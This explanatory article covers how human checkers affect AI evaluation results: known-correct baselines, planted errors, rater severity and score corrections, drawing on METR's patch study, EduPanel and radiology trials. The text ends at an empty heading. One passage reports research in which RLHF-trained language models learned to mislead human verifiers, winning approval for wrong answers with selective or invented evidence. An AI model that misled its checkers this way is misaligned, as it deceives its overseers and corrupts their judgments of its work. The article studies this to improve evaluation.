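# Verifier controls in human evaluation of AI outputs: known-correct baselines, multi-rater agreement and experience stratification

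## What is measured when people check AI outputs?

In human evaluation, people judge the outputs of an AI system. Companies and researchers use it when no automatic test can determine whether an output is correct or good enough to use. The result, such as the share of outputs that people accepted, depends on the checkers as well as the system, though it is usually reported as a property of the system. A strict checker lowers that share, a careless one may raise it, and a change of staff can shift it while the system stays the same. Verifier controls are procedures for estimating how much of a result comes from the checkers.

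The recruitment firm micro1 runs a voice-and-video AI agent that interviews job candidates, and it pays people to grade recordings of the interviews on points such as audio quality, delays and the structure of the conversation. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed 2,611 of these graded recordings from March to August 2026. One reviewer worked on every batch. A second joined in late May and took roughly half of each batch from then on, and his scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than hers on the same batches. His lower scores almost cancelled out the agent's improvement, so the raw average stayed almost flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. Once Zhang and Esposito removed the difference between reviewers, the rise was 0.102 a month. They could do this only because the two reviewers had graded overlapping batches, and they do not rule out that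 a changing mix of candidates contributed to the improvement.

### The basic quantities

A verifier is a person who judges whether an AI output is correct or acceptable (other authors write rater, annotator, reader or reviewer). An item is one output given to a verifier to judge. In the simplest kind of study the verifier either accepts or rejects each item, and each item is in fact either correct or faulty by some standard that the researchers fixed beforehand. Four rates then describe the situation:

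- The true correctness rate, θ (theta), is the share of a system's outputs that really are correct.
- The observed acceptance rate, p, is the share of a system's outputs that verifiers accept.
- The correct-acceptance rate, a, is the share of correct items that a verifier accepts.
- The error-detection rate, r, is the share of faulty items that a verifier rejects.

Most studies are meant to estimate θ, but they measure p. The rates a and r can't be measured in ordinary checking because nobody yet knows which outputs were correct.

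Neither a nor r can be assumed to be close to 1, even among experts. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, open-source maintainers reviewed human-written code changes that their projects had already merged and accepted 68% of them. If merged code counts as correct, their a was about 0.68. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings, so r was 0.44 and a was 0.90.

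A verifier's acceptances have two origins. A share θ of the outputs is correct, and the verifier accepts a share a of those, which contributes aθ. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is faulty. The verifier rejects a share r of the faulty outputs and therefore lets through 1 − r of them, which contributes (1 − r)(1 − θ). No output is both correct and faulty, so the two contributions add up:

**p = aθ + (1 − r)(1 − θ)**

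Epidemiologists know this formula from medical testing, where θ is the share of people who have a disease, p the share who test positive, a the test's sensitivity and r its specificity. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, also derive it from the law of total probability. The estimator in their title solves the formula for θ and goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to AI models that grade other models' outputs. Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth and the AI judge as the fallible test, so using the formula for human checkers requires another source of correct answers.

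Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (a + r − 1)θ + (1 − r), so p changes by a + r − 1 points for each one-point change in θ. For a perfect verifier this factor is 1, and p equals θ. For a verifier who decides by tossing a coin, a and r are both 0.5, so the factor is zero and p stays at 50% however good the system is. The factor is also zero for a verifier who accepts everything, and p stays at 100%.

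### Two verifiers and two systems

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. Verifier A accepts 95% of correct outputs (a = 0.95) and rejects 90% of incorrect ones (r = 0.90). A then accepts 78% of all outputs, made up of 76% that are correct (0.95 × 0.80) and 2% that are incorrect (0.10 × 0.20). Verifier B accepts 70% of correct outputs (a = 0.70) and rejects 50% of incorrect ones (r = 0.50). B then accepts 66% of all outputs, made up of 56% that are correct (0.70 × 0.80) and 10% that are incorrect (0.50 × 0.20). The same system therefore scores 78% or 66% depending on who checks it.

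Now add a worse system, right only 65% of the time, and give it to the same two people.

| | System right 80% of the time | System right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier A (a = 0.95, r = 0.90) | 78% accepted | 65% accepted |
| Verifier B (a = 0.70, r = 0.50) | 66% accepted | 63% accepted |

If B checks the better system and A checks the worse one, the reported acceptance rates are 66% and 65%, even though the systems' true accuracy differs by 15 points. Having B check both systems would make the comparison fair but not very informative, because B's acceptance rate is only 3 points lower for the worse system, while A's is about 13 points lower. B would still accept 56% of the outputs of a system that was right only 30% of the time.

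Collecting more outputs does not solve this. With 100 outputs, chance would typically move A's acceptance rate for the better system by about 4 points in either direction, and with 10,000 by less than half a point. But B's rate for that system would converge on 66% rather than 80%.

Lee and colleagues point out that an imperfect verifier's raw acceptance rate tends to overstate the correctness of weak systems, which produce many errors that can be wrongly accepted, and understate that of strong ones, which produce many correct outputs that can be wrongly rejected. If a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs (a = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (r = 0.7), the raw rate is too high for systems that are correct less than 75% of the time and too low for those correct more often. Raw scores therefore tend to understate the differences between systems, and the worse the verifier, the more they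 do so.

### Why verdicts vary

The formula treats a and r as fixed for each verifier, but in practice a verdict varies for several reasons. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) separates these reasons by treating the system as the thing being measured and everything else as a possible disturbance. The judges there are AI models, but the same breakdown applies to people.

Studies are usually meant to measure differences between systems, but these can account for little of the variation in scores. Anand found that they made up only 4.1 to 4.5% of it on two widely used chatbot benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. The share was also small in the interview data. Zhang and Esposito report that the fortnight of an interview, which would reflect any change in the agent, explained 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised the figure to 16.2%.

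**Item difficulty.** Some outputs are harder to judge than others. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found that people have more trouble noticing a missing step in an argument than a contradiction or an invented fact, probably because an omission leaves nothing visible to flag. A verifier who happens to receive harder items will look less able than a colleague who does not.

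Severity is a verifier's stable tendency to judge more harshly or leniently than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, warn that two equally good models can receive different ratings because one rater is harsher. When they reanalysed human ratings of machine-written news summaries, adjusting for the raters changed the ranking of the summarisers. Expertise does not remove such differences. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate the same 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. Agreement was poor, with intraclass correlations (a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement) between 0.087 and 0.295. Much of the disagreement came from some psychiatrists rating consistently higher than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.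 Through interviews, the researchers traced it to different views of good clinical practice. In such a case, it is debatable whether a single θ exists.

The interview study suggests that one number per reviewer does not capture severity. The second reviewer scored far lower than the first on delays but almost the same on conversation structure. Although he was the stricter of the two on graded qualities, he was more lenient on critical failures, flagging them about 2 percentage points less often than she did within the same batches.

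**Verifier-by-system interaction.** This is the part of a verifier's skill or severity that changes with the system being checked. For example, someone who dislikes long answers will mark down a verbose system but not a terse one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the same rater's severity varied between summarisers, though some of their estimates rest on few ratings. This interaction can favour one system over another even when the same people check both. It is also easy to infer an interaction where none exists. In the table above, A and B differ by 12 points on the better system and by only 2 on the worse one, but the gap shrinks because the mix of correct and faulty outputs is different, not because either person's a or r has changed.

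**Leftover noise.** The same person may judge the same item differently on another day because they are tired, make a slip or find the case borderline. If each verifier judges each item only once, researchers cannot separate this inconsistency from the verifier's particular reaction to that output. For this reason, Anand had every judgment made three times. Statistical models can estimate the sizes of all these parts if the study assigns items to verifiers in a suitable way.

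### How often a system errs, and how easily people notice

Some of what looks like verifier error is due to the AI system. Researchers may want to know how often the outputs are wrong, which is 1 − θ, and also how easily people find the errors, which is reflected in r. Either can change without the other changing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed this by comparing language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. In one set-up, verifiers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, along with the model's argument for it. After the training, approval rose by 6 percentage points while correctness barely improved. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, verifiers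 accepted 41.0% of the original model's answers and 65.1% of the trained model's. In the notation used here, r fell from 0.59 to about 0.35. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance with selective or invented evidence. The models were small by today's standards, but this mechanism does not depend on size.

If the system that is right 80% of the time began to make errors that were harder to spot, so that verifier A's r dropped from 0.90 to 0.60, A's acceptance rate would rise from 78% to 84%. The system would seem to have improved, although its error rate had not changed.

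More capable systems may produce wrong answers that are harder to reject, even without any pressure to persuade. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which used AI models as verifiers, found that weaker models make more surface errors, such as self-contradictions, which help verifiers reject their wrong answers. If the same holds for people, a better system will have a higher θ and a lower r, and a study that assumes the same r for every system will get the comparison wrong.

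Which property matters more depends on how people will use the system. If verifiers catch 50% of the errors of the system that is right 80% of the time, and 90% of the errors of the system that is right 65% of the time, unnoticed errors make up 10% of the first system's outputs and 3.5% of the second's. The first system is clearly better for unsupervised use. The second may be safer where a person checks every output and a missed error is costly, although it creates more work. A study of supervised use should therefore keep this difference in r in its results, because it is part of the system's effect on the people who check it.

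### Three controls and their origins

Researchers measure verifiers' accuracy with known items, whose correctness they established before the study. They estimate a from the correct items and r from the faulty ones. To measure consistency, they use repeated judgments, in which several verifiers check the same items. Stratification, which here means analysing verifiers separately by experience, shows which verifiers a result depends on.

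Consistent measurements can still be inaccurate. The textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Similarly, verifiers who all overlook the same kind of error can agree with one another and still be wrong.

The methods are older than the AI systems they are now applied to. Measures of agreement come largely from content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories and need to show that other people would sort them the same way. Models of severity come from educational testing, and the formula for p comes from the evaluation of medical tests. Conditions in AI evaluation are often less favourable than in those fields. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that large testing companies employ big pools of trained and calibrated raters, so a few harsh ones make little difference. AI developers often hire smaller, temporary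 groups, where a single harsh verifier can shift the result.

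## What does a baseline on known-correct outputs show?

To estimate a, researchers mix known-correct items into the outputs under test and record the share of these items that verifiers accept. The remaining share, 1 − a, is the false-rejection rate.

False rejections can outnumber real errors. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and its verifiers accept 68% of correct outputs. Out of every 100 outputs, they will reject about 26 correct ones, though only 20 are faulty. Without a baseline, these 26 rejections look like system errors.

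### Building the baseline

The evidence that an item is correct should come from a source other than the verifiers. It might be a set of tests for software, or a more detailed scan of the same patient for an X-ray report. Many studies rely on the weaker evidence that somebody accepted the item once before.

Known-correct items should also resemble the real ones in length, difficulty and format. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021), online workers drew a box around every face in a photograph, and their accuracy fell steadily as the number of faces rose. If checking AI outputs follows the same pattern, the estimate of a from a baseline of short, easy items will be too high.

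Verifiers should not know which items are the known-correct ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they were to accept, without requesting more explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and was worded differently, so authorship may explain only part of that gap. Still, verifiers who can see that the known-correct items came from people may be easier on them, which would make the baseline too high to apply to AI outputs.

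The time each check took and the reason for each rejection are worth recording along with the verdict. The time spent on known-correct items shows how long checking takes when there are no errors to find. If a system's outputs take longer to check than correct items of the same length, the system is adding to the verifier's work. Times can also reveal carelessness, since a verifier who accepts everything has a perfect a but may have spent ten seconds on items that take two minutes to read. Reasons help to interpret the rejections. A verifier who reports a nonexistent bug has made a mistake, but one who dislikes the code's layout may be applying a stricter standard than the researchers did.

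Few studies record acceptance, errors and time in a usable form. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports and could not pool results for any of the three because they were reported too unevenly. They judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias. The findings on time were mixed. In a brain MRI study, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but having AI draft the report's conclusions increased editing time.

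### METR's study of software patches

METR's March 2026 study looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a code change) for each issue, and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR wanted to know how many passing patches would satisfy a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its main code.

METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Together they reviewed 296 AI patches, written by five models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The automated grader had passed 265 of the patches. METR included the 31 that failed to check whether the grader was rejecting good patches. It found this on only 1 of the 27 issues these patches addressed, so its main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the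 grader.

The known-correct items were 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR chose them at random from the human solutions to the same 95 issues that the models had attempted, so the tasks were similarly difficult. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them which ones, or that the projects had merged them. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, but without their usual automated checks. METR sent the patches in waves that never contained the same issue twice, to keep the maintainers from comparing solutions side by side.

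For each patch, the maintainers gave a verdict, a reason for any rejection, the time the review took, their confidence, and an estimate of how close the patch was to being ready to merge, as a percentage. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, but their readiness estimates for all the human patches averaged 90%, and about 85% of those estimates were 80% or higher. Many of the rejections therefore seem to have concerned finishing touches, and METR attributes them partly to the maintainers' subjective judgment.

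The reasons for rejection showed differences between the models that acceptance rates alone would have hidden. For example, maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the newer model's failures were now due to code quality, whereas the older model's patches had failed the tests. The same breakdown for the 15 or so rejected human patches would help show whether the maintainers disliked their style or thought they contained bugs. METR collected review times but reports no results for them, so the study provides a false-rejection baseline but no time baseline.

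### What normalising changes

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline to allow for the maintainers' strictness. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets a normalised score of 50%. The automated grader passed all the human patches, so the scores it gives stay the same.

| Automated grader minus maintainers | Raw | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in pass rate | 34.9 points (standard error 2.2) | 24.2 points (2.7) |
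| Difference in yearly improvement | 15.5 points (4.6) | 9.6 points (5.5) |

These gaps imply that the grader passed 57.6% of the AI patches on average, while the maintainers accepted about 22.7%, or 33.4% after normalising by the rate at which they accept merged human work. Normalising therefore removes nearly a third of the raw gap.

The finding about progress over time is much weaker. In the raw data, the maintainers' scores rise more slowly than the grader's, and the difference is more than three standard errors from zero. Dividing the maintainers' scores by 0.68 increases both the scores and their yearly improvement by nearly half. The difference is then less than two standard errors from zero and no longer significant at the 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the analysis includes only models that were the best available when they came out. METR treats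 the trend as weak evidence.

Dividing the acceptance rate by a, the share of known-correct outputs that verifiers accept, gives the true correctness rate only if verifiers reject every faulty output. The previous section's careless verifier B had an a of 0.70 and accepted 66% of the outputs of a system that was right 80% of the time. Dividing 66% by 0.70 gives 94% instead of 80%, so researchers also need known-faulty items to measure how often verifiers accept faulty outputs.

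METR points out that human developers usually revise their patches after feedback, while the models had one attempt. It also expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems the maintainers found. A normalised score of 50% therefore does not mean that a model is half as good as a human programmer.

### How much can 47 patches establish?

METR's error bars leave out the considerable uncertainty in the baseline. An acceptance rate of 68% corresponds to 32 of the 47 patches. Its standard error is the square root of 0.68 × 0.32 / 47, or about 0.068, which gives a 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) of roughly 55% to 81%. A raw score of 34% could therefore normalise to between 42% (34 / 0.81) and 62% (34 / 0.55).

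The main finding holds over the same range of baselines. The average gap between grader and maintainers runs from about 16 to 30 points, and would be zero only if the true baseline were about 39%. The difference in yearly improvement runs from about 5 to 13 points, before adding the uncertainty that METR did include. The baseline doesn't affect the ranking of the five models, because METR divides all their scores by it. An imprecise baseline matters most when researchers compare human verdicts with another measure, or compare groups of verifiers that each have their own baseline.

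Narrowing the interval takes many known-correct items. With acceptance near 68%, a margin of 10 points either way requires about 84, and a margin of 5 points about 330. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from crowdsourcing that the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. For someone who judged 296 items, that would be 17, which leaves a margin of about 22 points. The rule was devised for weighing one worker's answers against another's, so it can't be relied on when researchers will divide by the estimated acceptance rate.

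The 55% to 81% interval also covers only the uncertainty from METR's sampling of patches. It doesn't account for the choice of the four maintainers, and another four might have been harsher or more lenient. The normalised gap varied considerably by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had a single maintainer, its larger gap could reflect a strict person, a strict project or worse patches.

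Each patch had only one reviewer, so when a maintainer rejected a patch, nobody can tell whether the maintainer was strict or the patch was hard to judge. A separate baseline for each maintainer could have helped, but an even split would have left about 12 human patches per person, too few for a precise estimate. A maintainer who accepted 8 of 12 could have a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 39% to 86%.

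### Radiologists' reports as a baseline

Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a larger scale in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*. They asked four radiologists whether they would sign chest X-ray reports as their own without changes. The radiologists accepted 70.5% of the reports by a specialised AI model and only 73.3% of those by other radiologists, so the model's score was close to the human baseline. They accepted 29.6% of the reports by the general-purpose model GPT-4Vision, far below that baseline.

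*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used X-rays of 478 emergency patients. Three chest radiologists each judged six reports per patient, five by AI models and one by the radiologist who had originally read the X-ray. They saw the reports in random order and weren't told the source of each. *CXR-LLaVA*, which describes another AI model for chest X-rays, includes a similar comparison. Both studies counted acceptances in two ways.

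| | Acceptable with at most minor revision | Acceptable as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues: radiologists | 74.3% | 43.5% |
| Lim and colleagues: AIRead (best AI model) | 84.5% | 58.2% |
| *CXR-LLaVA*: original reports | 84.0% | 54.0% |
| *CXR-LLaVA*: AI model | 72.7% | 51.3% |

The baseline falls by about 30 points when outputs that need minor revisions no longer count as acceptable, so a baseline measured for one question can't be used for another. The question also affects how a model compares with the baseline. The model in *CXR-LLaVA* reaches 87% of the human baseline when minor revisions are allowed and 95% when they aren't.

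AIRead's normalised score would be 114% or 134%, which is impossible for a correctness rate. Either some of the human reports were wrong, or the readers were rewarding something besides correctness. The first is very likely, since the readers found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 13.9% of their verdicts on human reports. Residents, who are still in training, also wrote most of the reports from before March 2024. (The study lists AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai, among its author affiliations.) The human score in such a study is a useful point of comparison, but it does not estimate *a*.

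### Correct, or merely accepted once?

The radiology results show that a baseline built from finished human work can contain errors. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* describes one evaluation in which original human reports averaged 0.10 clinically significant errors each, compared with 0.29 for AI reports. A verifier who accepted all the human reports would have missed errors.

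A 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, shows that a single acceptance can be weak evidence of a paper's quality. The organisers sent 10% of the submitted papers to two committees, neither of which knew about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Accepting the same number of papers at random would have given about 77%. If one committee's accepted papers were used as known-correct items, the baseline acceptance rate would be about 49%, and nobody could tell whether the second committee had been too harsh or the first too lenient. For many papers there may be no right answer. The two committees disagreed on 23% of all papers, but on only 16% once the organisers made allowance for decisions marked as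 borderline.

There is stronger evidence that METR's merged patches are correct, because they also passed the tests. However, tests measure little of code quality, and some of the patches may have deserved rejection. If 10% of them did, and the maintainers rejected all of those, then they accepted 68 of every 90 good patches, or 76%. A raw score of 34% would then normalise to 45% instead of 50%. Hidden faults in the baseline items therefore tend to inflate the AI system's normalised score.

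Lim and colleagues checked the findings in each report against an independent source, a CT scan that every patient had on the same day. This measures how much a report missed, but it is a severe standard because a CT scan shows far more than an X-ray can.

In machine translation, known-good items have exposed bad verifiers. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a competition in which crowd workers had ranked a human Chinese–English translation last of nine. Professional translators put the human translations first, but also marked errors in them, so even these were not strictly known-correct. Verifiers who preferred the machine in 2021 were probably doing a poor job, but those who prefer it now may be right, because *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that machine translations have overtaken the human reference on accuracy.

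### Recognition, style and changing standards

Blinding can fail even if nobody reveals the source. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised patches that their own projects had merged, or guessed from the style that others came from an AI. Recognition would probably have made them more willing to accept the human patches. That would raise the baseline and make the normalised AI scores too low, whereas hidden faults would have the opposite effect. METR's data do not show which effect was larger. One way to check for this is to have verifiers guess the source of each item afterwards and compare their guesses with chance.

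METR tested whether maintainers became harsher as they saw more patches for the same issue, and found that they did not. Each later wave changed the chance of acceptance by 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

Differences in style are hard to hide. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the radiologists' reports had a median length of 5 words, while the medians for the AI models ranged from 10 to 275, so a reader could soon learn to tell them apart. Length also affects the kinds of errors a report can contain, since a five-word report makes few claims that could be false but can easily leave something out. Researchers can reduce the mismatch by rewriting the human reports in the system's format, or by using AI outputs that experts have confirmed as correct. Confirmed outputs match the style exactly, but they may come from easier cases than average because the system got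 them right.

Standards also change over time. The maintainers in METR's study judged old patches by their present standards, which may be stricter than those the projects used when they merged the patches. Dividing by the baseline removes some of this effect, because the maintainers judged the AI patches by the same present standards. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more code, so each round of evaluation needs a fresh baseline rather than the 68% from this study.

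### Gold questions in crowdsourcing

Companies that pay online workers to label data have long mixed in questions with known answers, called gold questions, mainly to find careless workers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds on 90 people who were choosing the better of two AI responses. Some gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear winner, and others contained an obvious instruction, such as to select the first option. The researchers compared workers who answered all their gold questions correctly with those who got at least one wrong. The two groups differed more in accuracy on the remaining questions when the gold questions looked ordinary, which suggests that attention checks that are easy to spot are a weaker guide to how well someone does the real work.

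Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions with near-certain answers. They chose pairs on which an AI model trained to predict human preferences was most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the human choice for over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Such pairs work for catching people who click at random, but they are also the easiest items. A worker's score on them would overstate a for ordinary outputs, so gold questions chosen this way should not serve as the baseline for normalising a system's score.

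Secrecy is difficult to maintain too. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers may spot and flag gold questions that come from a small pool and keep reappearing. In their experiment, they instead told workers how they had done on each gold question. The most effective version of this feedback made the boxes around faces about 7% more accurate. Because the feedback trained the workers, a baseline from these questions would apply only to verifiers who receive the same feedback.

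## Why are planted errors needed too, and how are scores corrected?

A verifier who accepts everything scores 100% on known-correct items. To expose such a verifier, researchers need known-faulty items, which contain an error they planted or confirmed beforehand. These give the error-detection rate r, which is zero for someone who accepts everything. Known-faulty items alone would be just as misleading, because a verifier who rejects everything catches every error.

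A verifier can also reject a faulty item by luck. Someone who wrongly rejects 10% of correct items will probably reject some faulty ones for equally bad reasons. Researchers can detect these lucky rejections by asking verifiers to say what the error is. When correcting an acceptance rate, they should still count every rejection, whatever the reason given, because an item rejected for the wrong reason has still not been accepted.

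### Where known-faulty items come from

Researchers can plant errors in correct outputs or collect errors that a system made on its own. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. Its five datasets contain long solutions to difficult questions, some sound and some flawed, with expert notes on most of the flaws.

Three of the datasets contain planted errors. For university-level problems in mathematics and science, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert an error into an expert's solution and mark its location. They checked and revised each result by hand, and kept 95 of the 187 problems. Four of those corrupted solutions still reach the right answer, so a verifier who looked only at the answer would accept them. For graduate-level science questions, they asked specialists to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, and the specialists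 changed 165 of the 198 drafts. For programming problems, GPT-4 inserted a bug, and the researchers kept a program only if it failed the original tests. They then picked 325 programs whose bugs GPT-4 itself had overlooked.

The other two datasets contain errors that AI models made unprompted. The first contains GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that 80% of the answers were wrong. Two clinicians judged each answer and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, and the researchers marked these as unreliable. The second contains AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, which experts checked sentence by sentence. For 20% of the sentences in the surgical arguments, the two reviewers disagreed about whether there was a problem.

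With a planted error, researchers know exactly what is wrong and where. Collected errors are more realistic, but somebody has to find them first, so a collection leaves out the errors that its reviewers overlooked. Because those are likely to be the hardest, r measured on the collection will tend to be too high.

### Matching the difficulty of real errors

The value of r depends heavily on which errors researchers plant. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems searched scientific papers for planted errors of graded severity, and almost all caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.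 Without omissions in the set, every reviewer would have scored higher. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

For human raters, r also depends on which errors are planted. The experts in *EduPanel* caught the largest planted errors nearly twice as often as the smallest, so a different mix of sizes would have changed their r.

One remedy is to have experts examine a sample of the system's outputs closely, sort the errors they find by type and size, and plant errors in the same proportions. Reporting r for each type also lets other researchers adjust the result. If verifiers catch 30% of omissions and 80% of contradictions, a set with equal numbers of each gives an r of 0.55. But if 70% of the system's real errors are omissions and the rest are contradictions, the r for that system is 0.45.

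### The EduPanel experiment

EduPanel rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In the July 2026 study, 12 experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw EduPanel's 120 ratings and the reasons for them, and rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. The researchers told them that EduPanel could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its ratings.

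The researchers replaced 34 ratings with scores at least two points away from the originals. They later dropped 8, for example because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. That left 26 planted errors, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered ratings within one point of a reference score.

An agreement score of 1 or 2 counted as a rejection, including in the first section's figures of 44% of planted errors caught and 10% of correct ratings wrongly rejected. The experts caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

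These percentages depend on the cut-off. If a neutral score of 3 also counted as a rejection, the experts would catch more errors and raise more false alarms. The planted errors had an average agreement score of 2.73, so many of them probably got a 3 and were counted as missed.

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a cut-off. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of false alarms as the cut-off moves across the scale. The area under it equals the probability that a verifier rates a randomly chosen faulty item worse than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The experts' AUC was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.80. An accept-or-reject verdict would have given only the average of a and r, (0.90 + 0.44) / 2 = 0.67, so asking for degrees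 of agreement yielded more information from the same checks.

The reference scores are a weak point because a single researcher set them after reading the AI's comments. However, the AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 when the team derived the references from the experts' own initial ratings in four different ways. A more serious limit is that the team excluded planted errors that required subject knowledge. In one biology video, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation. The 44% figure is therefore probably too high for ratings that depend on subject knowledge.

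### Separating skill from caution

A low r can mean that verifiers can't tell faulty items from correct ones, or that they notice something odd but hesitate to reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, provides a separate measure for each.

The theory assumes that every item gives the verifier some impression of wrongness. Faulty items give stronger impressions on average than correct ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. In the usual version, they follow bell curves with the same spread. The verifier rejects an item when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. The sensitivity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the verifier is reluctant to reject.

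Both come from the two rejection rates. If z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the curve below it, then

**d′ = z(r) − z(1 − a)**

**c = −½ [z(r) + z(1 − a)]**

For the EduPanel experts, z(0.44) is about −0.15 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, which gives d′ ≈ 1.13 and c ≈ 0.72. The experts could distinguish faulty ratings from correct ones moderately well, but they needed strong evidence before they rejected one. With the same skill and a threshold at the midpoint, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and wrongly rejected 29% of the correct ratings. Training people to recognise errors should raise d′, and telling them to be stricter should mainly lower c.

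The bell-curve assumption fits these data reasonably well. A d′ of 1.13 implies an AUC of about 0.79, close to the measured 0.77. However, these values come from the pooled verdicts of 12 people, who may have had different thresholds, and pooling across different thresholds usually gives a lower d′ than a typical individual's.

With few items per person, someone may catch every error, which gives a rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common fix replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. A verifier who catches 10 out of 10 errors then counts as having caught 95%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses this fix in a meta-analysis.

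### Correcting the acceptance rate

Once researchers know a and r, they can work backwards from the acceptance rate p to the true correctness rate θ. The first section gave p = (a + r − 1)θ + (1 − r). Subtracting 1 − r from both sides and dividing by a + r − 1 gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

**θ = (p + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)**

If r is 1, this reduces to p / a, the normalised score from the previous section. The table shows how much a lower r changes the result when verifiers accept 34% of a system's outputs and 68% of known-correct items.

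| Error-detection rate r | Correct outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | Faulty outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | True correctness rate θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 34 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 6 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 14 | 0.29 |

The 68% is METR's baseline, but METR did not measure r, so these figures illustrate the formula and are not new estimates for the models it tested.

If r were 0.66, the formula would give zero, because verifiers who let through 34% of faulty outputs would accept 34% even if every output were faulty. Below that, the estimate is negative, a sign that at least one of the measured rates doesn't apply to these outputs or that chance has distorted the estimate.

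When a and r are the same for two systems, the correction also widens the gap between them, because the difference in θ is the difference in p divided by a + r − 1. A 10-point gap in acceptance corresponds to a true gap of 15 points if r is 1, but 21 points if r is 0.80. Dividing by the known-correct baseline alone therefore makes systems look more alike than they are and, when p is below a, better than they are.

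### When the correction fails

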